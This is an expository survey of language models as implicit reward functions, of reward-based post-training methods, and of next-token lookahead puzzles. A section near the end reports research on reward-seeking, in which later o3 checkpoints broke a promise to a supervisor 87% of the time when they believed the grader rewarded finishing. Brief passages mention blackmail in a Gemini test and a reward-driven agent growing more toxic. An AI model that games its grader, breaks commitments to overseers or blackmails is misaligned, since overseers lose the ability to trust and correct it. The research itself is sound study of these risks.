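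To write from left to right, a model needs a probability for each token given the ones before it. The chain rule supplies this:

$$\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\frac{p(y_{\le t}\mid x)}{p(y_{<t}\mid x)}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the response before token $t$, and $y_{\le t}$ also includes that token. The probability of an unfinished response is the sum of the probabilities of all responses that begin with it.

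| First letter | Weight if A follows | Weight if B follows | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 9 | 9/19 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10/19 |

The best string starts with A, but the model starts with B slightly more often because the sum counts every continuation, not just the best one. AA still appears with the correct probability, because the model writes a second A 8/9 of the time after the first, and 9/19 × 8/9 = 8/19.

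Choosing the most probable letter at each step therefore misses the best string. Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.5 also doesn't help. It squares the letter probabilities before rescaling, which reduces the chance of starting with A from 47% to 45%. Squaring the weights of whole strings would raise it to 57%.

### The soft Bellman equation

Blondel and colleagues write the same sums as logarithms. Let $r(s,a)$ be the immediate reward for adding token $a$ to the text so far, $s$. These rewards add up to $R$, and if there is no natural way to divide $R$ among the tokens, the last token can receive all of it. The score $q$ and the soft value $V$ are then

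$$q(s,a)=r(s,a)+V(s\oplus a),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{a'}\exp q(s,a')$$

where $s\oplus a$ is the text with $a$ appended, and $V$ is zero once the response has ended. In the example, the first letter earns nothing and the second earns the log of the string's weight. The soft value is log 9 (2.20) after A and log 10 (2.30) after B, and a softmax over these two scores gives 9/19 and 10/19 again.

This is the soft Bellman equation. It replaces the maximum in the earlier rule for $Q^*$ with the log of a sum of exponentials (log-sum-exp). It also has no discount, and it needs no average over next states because appending a token has only one possible result.

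The log-sum-exp is the highest achievable sum of expected reward and entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning maximises this sum instead of reward alone. The expected reward is 1.85 and the entropy 0.35 after A, compared with 1.61 and 0.69 after B. B has the higher sum, despite its lower expected reward, because its two continuations are equally likely. A planner that maximised only reward would compare the best continuations, 2.08 and 1.61, and choose A.

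The equation gives a bijection between reward functions $r$ and score functions $q$. Computing $r$ from $q$ is easy because it only requires subtracting the next soft value, but computing $q$ from $r$ requires a sum over all continuations, whose number grows exponentially with length.

Next-token training avoids computing that sum explicitly. Blondel and colleagues prove that the lowest possible next-token loss equals the lowest possible loss of an energy-based model trained on the same responses, if both models can represent any function. They checked this with small transformers on sequences short enough for them to compute every sum exactly. The two kinds of model had similar losses throughout training and converged to the same value.

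### Every language model has some reward

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) showed that a language model's logits are always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. This is true even of an untrained network with random weights, or a model that ignores everything but the previous word, so it is not evidence of foresight.

The model's behaviour doesn't determine the reward for each token either. Adding the same number to all the logits at one point in a text leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it changes the soft value there and shifts reward between neighbouring tokens. In the example, if we set every score to the log-probability of its letter, the soft value would be zero everywhere, and the rewards for the string AA would be log(9/19) for the first letter and log(8/9) for the second. The strings would appear as often as before, but all the future value would have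 moved into the immediate rewards, so no score would include any.

Only the total for a complete response is fixed, up to a constant that depends on the prompt:

$$\sum_t r(s_t,y_t)=\log p(y\mid x)+V(x)$$

For a base model, then, the implied reward of a response is its log-probability as a piece of text. If the weights in the example are counts of what people wrote, AA has the highest reward because it is the most common string. A popular falsehood can therefore be the response with the highest reward on questions like those in TruthfulQA.

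Rafailov and colleagues were mainly interested in models whose reward has another source. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, using the ratio of each answer's probability to its probability under a reference model. Training widens the gap between the two ratios in favour of the answer people preferred, though both ratios can fall along the way. The implied reward for a token is

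$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the model before this training, and β is a scaling constant. Here the reward reflects human judgements of answers, and not just how common they are.

Rafailov and colleagues scored two summaries of a post about a job offer. One was accurate, and in the other they had changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management position. The trained model gave the false details low rewards and gave the remaining words similar rewards in both versions, although its training data only compared whole summaries. They call this an early, qualitative sign that the model can identify which tokens made an answer good or bad.

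They also tested ordinary beam search, which keeps the most probable partial answers. In the two-letter example, keeping both A and B for one step is enough to find AA. If a model's scores are soft Q-values, its log-probabilities already include future value, so this search needs no separate value function. When a 2.8-billion-parameter model wrote summaries, keeping five partial answers instead of one raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10–15%. With more partial answers, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which suggests that the search had begun to exploit errors in the learned reward.

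### Imitation as inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded behaviour and looks for a reward that would make it optimal. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) connected this to language models by presenting one such method, inverse soft Q-learning, as maximum likelihood with an additional term. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that ordinary next-token training is already an offline version of it. For each recorded token, the method maximises

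$$Q(s,a)-\log\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')$$

If $Q$ is the logit, this equals the token's log-probability. A trained model's logits therefore solve the inverse problem. Li, Xu and colleagues recover a reward from these logits and call it "endogenous".

They tested whether this reward could pick the better of two answers. On the benchmark RM-Bench it was right 70.2% of the time, against 70.1% for the best of four reward models trained for the purpose. It did better than that model in chat (84.7% against 69.5%) but worse in mathematics (56.7% against 60.6%) and code (53.2% against 54.5%). Guessing would score about 50%. The test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, so it can't show that text alone produced the reward.

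In a second test, which is closer to the question, they trained the version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B without instruction tuning by reinforcement learning on its own endogenous reward. Its average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. They didn't compare this with training on an uninformative reward, so it is unclear how much of the gain depended on what the reward measured. In the example they print, the original model fails to solve the problem and drifts into nonsense and Python code, while the trained model gives a short solution.

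Maximising the reward could plausibly improve the model even if the reward were only log-probability, because the model would concentrate on its most probable complete answer. In the two-letter example, it would write AA every time instead of 8/19 of the time. As with the chess models, this helps when people's mistakes differ and the most common answer is right. This explanation is also consistent with the proof by Li, Xu and colleagues that repeating the process adds nothing, because the new model is already optimal for the reward it implies.

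Li, Xu and colleagues also prove that their bound on the shortfall from the expert grows with the square of the answer's length for ordinary imitation, but only in proportion to the length after reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward. The proof assumes that the people who wrote the data were already optimal for the true reward, apart from the entropy term, which is reasonable for carefully chosen demonstrations but a poor assumption for internet text. They also warn that a model could reward itself for falsehoods that match its training data.

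Raw log-probability also favours short answers, since each token adds a negative number or zero. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each total −6.9, while a hundred with a probability of 0.9 each total −10.5. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove a similar equivalence for fine-tuning on demonstrations. They avoid the bias towards short answers by subtracting the log-probability under a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning. When they changed a multiplier in a wage calculation from 1.2 to 2.2, the reward was low at the wrong digit. Reinforcement learning with this reward improved on the fine-tuned versions of all four base models they tried. But the reward measures what the second half of fine-tuning changed, so it reflects the chosen demonstrations more than the original training text.

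### Criticism of implicit rewards

Some researchers doubt that these rewards can replace separate reward models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats pretraining as behaviour cloning and argues that developers still need explicit reward models. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, object that the endogenous reward mainly measures how likely the model is to produce a piece of reasoning, not whether the reasoning is sound, a problem they call "mimetic bias". Their method samples several solutions, keeps those that pass a final check, and penalises reasoning that departs from what these have in common. They report 8.5–14.2% better reasoning accuracy than with standard endogenous rewards, but the check supplies information that likelihood alone does not.

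The implicit reward that DPO learns from preferences has a different weakness. Lin, Seto and colleagues found in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* that it generalises poorly. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause by comparing it with an explicit reward model, which computes a single score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer. They trained both kinds of reward model from the same language models and on the same pairs of answers, in which the preferred answer agreed with a statement and the other disagreed.

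The explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original answers perfectly. When Razin and colleagues paraphrased the answers, the explicit models still ranked all of them correctly, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. Their analysis shows that this can happen because raising the probability of one wording can lower that of others with the same meaning. In tests with real chat and mathematics data, implicit rewards again did worse than explicit ones on reworded or translated answers, but did as well or better when the subject changed.

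These experiments don't test a base model's reward directly, but log-probability has a related problem. Suppose a model gives the true answer a probability of 60%, divided equally among ten wordings, and a false answer 40% in a single wording. Each true wording then has a probability of only 6%, so the false answer has the highest reward.

Razin and colleagues also rejected the popular explanation that implicit reward models do badly because they have to learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit models identified the valid route 99.3% of the time but could not generate any. A model can contain a usable reward without being a good policy, because a large relative increase in a tiny probability is enough to rank an answer correctly but still leaves the model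 almost certain never to write it.

### Computing the future

A lay summary of *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* describes a perfect next-word predictor as "acting as if it had planned out its entire response in advance". A model can act this way without planning. It can learn the 9/19 in the example by counting how many training strings start with A, without representing the second letter, because that count already sums over the possible second letters.

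On unfamiliar text, the network must estimate the sum from the text so far. For example, the exact score for the first step of a new proof depends on the total weight of all the proofs that could follow. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that their equivalence does not address how hard these scores are to learn, but they bound the KL divergence between the model's distribution and the exact one by $2T$ times the largest error in any score, where $T$ is the maximum length. For a response of up to 1,000 tokens with every score accurate to within 0.01, the bound is 20, which still allows very different distributions. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether trained networks learn to look ahead.

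The equation also assumes that nobody else writes any of the text. Suppose the model chooses the first letter but another person picks the second by tossing a coin. The average reward is then 1.04 after A and 1.61 after B, so B is better even for a planner that cares only about reward. With the same entropy term for the model's own choice, the optimal policy starts with A 36% of the time instead of 47%. The general soft Bellman equation handles this by averaging over what the other person might do. Using the log-sum-exp here would treat the coin toss as the model's own choice, which is the same optimism that Levine identified in control as inference. The same averaging applies to a customer's reply or a tool's output.

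## What does training on rewards add to a language model?

Some post-training methods barely change the prediction objective, while others replace it. The more a method changes the objective, the more the model's output can differ from text that people wrote.

### Fine-tuning on successes

The smallest change is to throw out the failures and keep predicting. Let $\mu(\tau)$ be the share of a response τ in the data and $R(\tau)$ its reward. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives the objective as

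$$J(\pi)=\sum_{\tau\in T^+}\mu(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\log\pi(\tau)$$

where $T^+$ contains the responses with a positive reward. This is the text version of cloning the best trajectories. If the reward is a yes or no, the best possible fit is the success-conditioned policy that Russo analysed, so filtering makes one step of policy improvement and then has nothing more to learn from the same data.

Qin and Springenberg argued in 2025 that this objective is also a lower bound on the one that reinforcement learning maximises, the model's own success rate. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets out the proof. It rewrites the success rate as an average over the data and applies the inequality $u\ge 1+\log u$ to the ratio $u=\pi(\tau)/\mu(\tau)$:

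$$\sum_\tau \mu(\tau)R(\tau)\,\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}\;\ge\;\sum_\tau \mu(\tau)R(\tau)\Big(1+\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}\Big)$$

Only $\log\pi(\tau)$ on the right side changes during training, so maximising that side is the same as filtered fine-tuning. The proof assumes that the model assigns zero probability to responses that the data could not contain.

At $u=1$ the two sides have the same value and slope, so a model that starts from the policy behind the data makes the same first small update under either objective. But tripling the probability of a successful response gives 3 on the left, the reinforcement learning side, and about 2.1 on the right, the filtered fine-tuning side. Cutting that probability to zero loses only the response's share on the left, but sends the right side to minus infinity. Filtered fine-tuning therefore keeps some probability on every successful response,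 whereas reinforcement learning can put it all on one.

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes Qin and Springenberg's remedy, which multiplies each example's loss by the ratio $u$ to tighten the bound as the model moves away from its data. These weights need clipping, to between 0.2 and 1.8, so that a few examples don't dominate.

Filtering also gives the model no examples of what to avoid. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, this keeps the model close to its data and limits its progress until it generates new samples. Filtering does not reliably remove the behaviour it targets, either. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Gemini that had only been through supervised fine-tuning. Its unwanted traits included blackmail in a contrived test and confusion about the date, both of which they traced largely to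 the "teacher" model that had written the training answers. Having a different teacher answer some small sets of prompts removed the traits, but dropping those prompts did not.

### When one step is not enough

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, illustrate the limit of a single step with film reviews. Good reviews tend to start with "The movie was" and bad ones with "The movie wasn't", but the very best also start with "The movie wasn't". Some invented numbers make the problem concrete:

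| Review | Share of the data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The movie was good | 50% | 1 |
| The movie wasn't good | 40% | −1 |
| The movie wasn't just good, it was superb | 10% | 2 |

In the data, "was" leads to an average score of 1 and "wasn't" to an average of −0.4. A one-step method estimates these averages and picks the better word, so it writes "was" and scores 1. Fine-tuning weighted by reward also starts with "was" 71% of the time. But the average for "wasn't" is low because the recorded reviewers usually went on to complain. A model that has already improved its later words would continue with "just good, it was superb", which raises the value of "wasn't" to 2. Discovering this takes a second round of evaluation. Dynamic programming carries out all the rounds, and repeated conditioning on fresh data eventually does too.

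Keeping only the reviews that score 2 would also find the best review, because here the model writes every word. Filtering is much less dependable in a conversation, because the best records may have scored well only through lucky replies from the other speaker, and the best sequence of moves may not appear in any of them.

Snell and colleagues' method, implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), adapts Kostrikov and colleagues' implicit Q-learning to tokens. A network estimates a value $V$ for the text so far and a value $Q$ for each possible next token by minimising

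$$\big(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2+\big|\tau-\mathbf 1[u<0]\big|\,u^2,\qquad u=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

Here τ is a setting between 0 and 1. At 0.5, $V$ is the average value of the recorded tokens, and as τ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the value of the best recorded token. The first term is an ordinary squared error, so $Q$ averages over the other speaker's possible replies. A high τ therefore makes the estimates optimistic only about the model's own words, without assuming that the other speaker will reply favorably. A further term, like the penalty in CQL, lowers the values of tokens that the records don't contain.

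To write, ILQL adjusts the probabilities of a second model, $\pi_0$, fine-tuned on the same data in the usual way:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(\kappa\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))\big)$$

where κ controls how far the values can override the imitation.

Snell and colleagues tested it on the picture-guessing conversations from Levine's essay, with the same three rewards. Each turn gets a reward of -1 if another model still can't identify the picture afterwards, and each penalised answer subtracts another 2.

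| Method | Standard | No yes/no answers | No uninformative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on everything | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |
| Fine-tuning on the best conversations | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| One step of improvement | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |

The recorded questions were already close to optimal under the standard reward, and value learning added nothing. Value learning helped when the reward favored behavior the recorded speakers had not been aiming for, but even then, most of the gain came from the first step of improvement. With the yes/no penalty, the Decision Transformer scored −6.70, between the scores for filtering and one-step improvement.

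On Reddit comments, ILQL and the one-step method avoided toxic replies completely, while a model fine-tuned only on non-toxic comments still wrote some. An ILQL agent trained to get upvotes almost always wrote comments that a classifier expected to be popular. Its reward did not include toxicity, and its comments were more toxic than the human comments in its data. Their average toxicity score was −5, the score for a moderately toxic comment, compared with −3.51 for plain fine-tuning.

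### Storing values in the token probabilities

In ILQL, the layers that output values start from random weights, so they don't use the probabilities that the model learned in pretraining. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024), in *Q-SFT*, suspect that this weakness is why supervised fine-tuning often did better than Q-learning in earlier tests on language tasks. *Q-SFT* instead stores the values in the token probabilities.

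It trains a model $p$ with a weighted version of the usual loss. The recorded token gets a weight $w$ instead of 1, and the remaining $1-w$ is spread evenly over all the other tokens. The weight is an estimate of the token's value:

$$w=r+\gamma\max_{a'}\frac{p(a'\mid s')}{\pi_0(a'\mid s')}$$

Suppose 40% of recorded speakers chose a token whose value is 0.5. Ignoring the small share spread over other tokens, the model learns a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Dividing this by 0.4, the token's probability under ordinary fine-tuning, recovers the value of 0.5. Hong and colleagues prove that, for tokens with a non-negligible value, the learned probability lies between $\pi_0(a\mid s)\,Q^*(s,a)$ and $Q^*(s,a)$, so the method does not overestimate the value. The proof requires total rewards of at most 1 and ignores sampling error. The final policy again multiplies $\pi_0$ by an exponential, this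 time of $p$.

The comparison covered tasks with many turns, including an online shop (WebShop) and household chores (ALFWorld). The prompted models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4V, were far larger than the trained ones but had not been trained on the tasks.

| Task | Prompted larger model | Fine-tuning | Earlier value method | Q-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle | −4.96 | −3.81 | −2.08 | −2.11 |
| Twenty questions | −13.2 | −17.3 | −14.2 | −13.1 |
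| Chess | 0 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| WebShop | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| ALFWorld, average of six chores (%) | 20.7 | 13.7 | 9.5 | 22.0 |

The earlier value method is an offline version of ArCHer on WebShop and ILQL on the other tasks. Both value methods clearly beat the recorded players' averages of −4.12 on Wordle and −17.3 on twenty questions. In chess, every trained agent scored below the recorded players' average of 0.21. ILQL did worse than plain fine-tuning on the chores, so learning values does not guarantee a better agent.

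Hong and colleagues' explanation gets some support from a test on the game twenty questions with a tenth of the data, where Q-SFT's lead over ILQL increased with the size of the pretrained model. However, all of the text-only models were versions of GPT-2. Each result also comes from 100 trials, so differences of a few points on a single chore mean little.

### Reweighting what the model already does

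ILQL and Q-SFT both multiply a model's probabilities by an exponential. The same form solves a problem that underlies much of post-training: maximise the reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. For whole responses $y$ to a prompt $x$,

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\frac1\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\kappa r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

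where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose correct answers earn 1, all others earn 0, and κ is 10. The odds of a correct answer then rise by a factor of about 22,000. If the starting model is right once in a thousand attempts, the new one is right 96% of the time. If it was right once in a billion attempts, the new one is right about once in 45,000. An answer with a probability of zero stays at zero however large its reward, and the penalty for giving it any probability would be infinite.

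Preference optimisation uses this formula in reverse. Solving it for $r$ gives $\frac1\kappa\log(\pi^*/\pi_0)$ plus a constant for the prompt, which is the implied reward that Rafailov and colleagues studied. Direct preference optimisation inserts it into a model of how people choose between two answers, a better one $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac1\kappa\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\frac1\kappa\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

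with $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The constant cancels because both answers respond to the same prompt. In its basic form this is an offline method, since the comparisons are fixed in advance. Unlike filtering, it learns from the rejected answers too.

### Practising on its own answers

Online reinforcement learning gives up the fixed record. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) puts the direction in which each kind of training moves the model side by side:

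$$\mathbb E_{(x,y^\star)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y^\star\mid x)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

Supervised fine-tuning, on the left, raises the probability of answers $y^\star$ that someone else wrote. Reinforcement learning, on the right, makes the same update on answers the model has just written, weighted by reward. The model therefore trains on the consequences of its own mistakes, which a fixed dataset can't provide.

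A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Training then makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If every answer fails and gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. With eight answers per group and a success rate of one in a thousand, fewer than 1% of groups contain a success. This is the coverage problem again, except that the model now generates its own training data.

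Some of the benefit may come from having the model practise on its own output rather than from the reward. In *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) had models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters write continuations only eight tokens long. They rewarded each continuation for resembling the reference text in the internal representations of a frozen copy of the model, and penalised it for resembling the model's other attempts. The reward did not depend on whether the code worked, but on a programming benchmark the method matched or beat reinforcement learning with a reward for correct programs.

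It also made the model better at predicting real text, while reinforcement learning on correctness made it markedly worse at this. The reference solutions also show what good code looks like, so the comparison isn't between reward and no information. But it shows that a gain after online training need not come from rewarding success.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

In 2025, researchers began debating whether online training teaches a model anything new. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$.

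*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models did better with many. The base models could also already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. The paper concludes that the base model limits the trained model's reasoning abilities, and that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, can add new ones.

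An invented example with two problems shows how the curves can cross:

| Model | Success on problem 1 | Success on problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 95% | 0.1% | 48% | 61% |

This crossing would not occur at the regularised optimum. With a correct reward, that optimum raises the chance of success on every problem the base model can solve at all, so pass@k should improve for every $k$. The base model's lead at large $k$ therefore suggests a flaw in the training. The trained model may have stopped sampling the unusual approach that solves the second problem, or habits that worked on the first problem may have spread to the second. The finding is good evidence that the training methods tested narrowed the range of approaches the models sample, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning has to do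 so.

The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas what a network learns from one prompt can affect its answers to others. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite side of the dispute for training with a curriculum, which controls the order of the problems. Suppose a solution needs two skills and the model applies each correctly 1% of the time. Both succeed together once in 10,000 attempts, too rarely to learn from. If training on easier problems first raises each skill to 90%, the combination works 81% of the time. The base model could already have produced that solution, but for long solutions this is little evidence of ability, since a network gives almost any text some tiny probability. The practical limit depends on how often successes appear while training can still use them.

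*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) measured how much a behaviour's starting frequency affects the gains from reinforcement learning. It predicted those gains from that frequency and from how much more reward the behaviour earned than the alternatives. In equations of this kind, which come from population genetics, a constant reward advantage raises a behaviour's log-odds at a constant rate, so a behaviour that starts at 0.01% would take about four times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 10%. With a learning constant fitted to a single run, the predictions correlated with the actual gains at 0.79 across 318 runs, better than predictions from the pass@k ceiling alone. The behaviours were ones that developers wanted in an aligned model, so the result may not apply to difficult mathematics.

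### What else does the reward select?

Training on rewards can also spread behaviour that the reward doesn't mention. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that one can score from the text alone, the change in its average level after an update is

$$\Delta T=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

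where $s$ is the trait score of a response and ω is the factor by which the update changed that response's probability. Suppose 40% of a model's answers follow a hint from the user and 75% of those are correct, compared with 50% of the rest. Overall, 60% are correct. Conditioning on success multiplies the probability of correct answers by 1/0.6 and removes the others, so the share that follows the hint rises from 40% to 50%. The reward was only for being correct.

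Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic questions with hints of varying accuracy, rewarding only correct answers. They then measured how much incorrect hints influenced its answers, and the equation closely tracked the changes in that influence. In a simpler simulation where they could compute everything exactly, a trait that appeared in none of the outputs could not grow, even if outputs with that trait would have received high reward.

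A particularly important trait is reward-seeking, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers in training. A reward-seeker resembles a Decision Transformer that chooses its own target return, because it works out what would earn a high return and acts accordingly without being asked for one.

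Ordinary tests can't detect this, because a reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers intend behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues therefore separated the two:

1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents in which the grader prefers one thing and the users or developers prefer the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
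3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how far their behaviour differed in the grader's favour.

They applied this to four stages of a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that left out safety training. On matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, later versions sided more with the grader. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against developers, changed much less. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed the tool to finish its task:

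| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader wanted. The late version was therefore very honest when it believed that the grader wanted honesty and its developers did not.

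Højmark and colleagues considered several explanations for the trend, including that later versions absorb the documents better, and found that none adequately accounts for it. The flat results for users against developers also count against the absorption explanation. But the evidence for an increase was mixed on two of the four main coding tests, and the method covers only tasks like the ones they tested.

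The effect also may not occur in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and did not find the effect.

Training on a wider variety of tasks could favor reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader wants. Suppose training makes 100 updates, ten on each of ten kinds of task, and each update multiplies the odds of any strategy that helped by 1.1. A trick that works on only one kind of task is reinforced ten times, so its probability rises from 10% to about 22%. Reward-seeking helps on every task, so it is reinforced 100 times and its probability rises from 0.1% to about 93%. This calculation ignores competition between the two strategies. *Physics of RL* finds the same pattern in a mathematical toy model, where enough variety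 makes reward-seeking win even from a very low starting probability.

If more varied training does favour reward-seeking, that is awkward for developers, because it is also the standard remedy for a model that has learned the wrong goal. This remedy works by including cases where the wrong goal earns less reward, but a model that correctly predicts its grader loses no reward in those cases. Such arguments are still mostly qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a way to test them with measurements by breaking down the change in a trait into the training pressures behind it.

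## Does next-token training teach a model to look ahead?

A perfect next-token predictor would have to take the future into account, because its exact scores include a sum over every possible continuation. But training may not produce such a predictor. This is hard to test on ordinary text, because nobody knows how far ahead a writer had to think before choosing a word. Researchers therefore use small puzzles in which the right first step depends on the final step.

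### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed the best-known of these puzzles. Several separate paths of equal length lead out from a central node. The prompt lists all the edges in random order, then names the start and a goal at the end of one path. The model has to write the path between them. If the paths are S–4–9–2 and S–7–1–5 and the goal is 5, the answer is S, 7, 1, 5.

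The puzzle is easy to solve backwards. The only edge into 5 comes from 1, and the only edge into 1 comes from 7. But the model has to write 7 first, so it must trace the whole path back before it writes anything.

Next-token training lets the model avoid this. For each token it predicts in training, its input contains the correct earlier tokens of the answer, a practice called teacher forcing. To predict 1, the model only needs to find the edge that starts at the 7 already in its input. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. The shortcut always gives the right token without using the goal. Once the model has learned it, the later tokens have almost no loss left, so the model can't learn to trace a path from them.

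The network can now learn that only from the first choice, where a partly correct solution does no better than guessing. If the solution chains five operations and the network has ten candidates for each, only one of the 100,000 combinations predicts the first node better than chance. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn from this signal grows exponentially with the number of operations.

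They trained several models on 200,000 examples each and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. These are the results for GPT-2 Large, in percent, with the start included in the number of nodes:

| Graph | Guessing a path | Ordinary training | Reversed answer | No correct prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 nodes | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 paths of 20 nodes | 50 | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
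| 5 paths of 5 nodes | 20 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 paths of 5 nodes | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 paths of 5 nodes | 5 | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

Models trained in the ordinary way did no better than guessing. Mamba, which doesn't use attention, failed in the same way, so the failure isn't specific to transformers. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random first node, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. The exception was the graph with 20 paths. GPT-2 Large still did no better than guessing when they trained it to predict only the first node. So the shortcut causes the failure by removing the help that the later nodes could have given in learning the first.

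### Why this is not a compounding error

A more familiar complaint about next-token prediction is that errors compound. A model that gets each token wrong 1% of the time has an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens. This argument is about generation and assumes that training has already produced a good predictor. In the path-star task, the predictor is already bad at the first token. But when given the correct first node, a small transformer completed even paths of length 40 with very few errors.

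The distinction affects how the failure can be fixed. If a model makes small, occasional errors, a program that checks its work and backtracks can recover the plan the model has learned. Such a program could also solve the path-star task by making the model try again until a path ends at the goal. But then the program would be choosing the path instead of the model, and the method would soon become impractical, because ten such choices in a row with five options each give almost ten million combinations.

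### Changing what the model has to predict

The two right-hand columns of the table show the remedies Bachmann and Nagarajan tried. Reversing the answer makes every step a single lookup, but it requires knowing in advance which order is easy.

The other remedy replaces the answer in the model's input with dummy tokens, so the model has to predict every node from the prompt alone. GPT-2 Large learned the last nodes first and worked backwards. To write the first node correctly, it must have computed the path internally, so a transformer can learn to look ahead in this sense. But the method failed completely on the graphs with longer paths or more of them, and models that started from random weights solved at most the easiest graph.

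*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) disputes that next-token prediction is at fault. Small transformers trained on a constant supply of new graphs still failed at the original task, but several small changes made it learnable. One was to hide or replace some of the earlier answer tokens. Another was to name a random node on the path as the target, instead of always the last node. When the target is nearby, the model has to trace only one or two edges, which is practice for tracing the whole path. Frydenlund argues that a model learns the task when its training includes such smaller versions, even if the shortcut remains available.

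This is a good reply to the claim that next-token training can't teach the task, but it is less reassuring about larger problems, because each of these changes stopped working as the graphs grew. Frydenlund also questions whether the task measures planning. In some runs the model identified the correct path but still couldn't connect its two ends, so the hard part seems to be following edges rather than choosing between paths.

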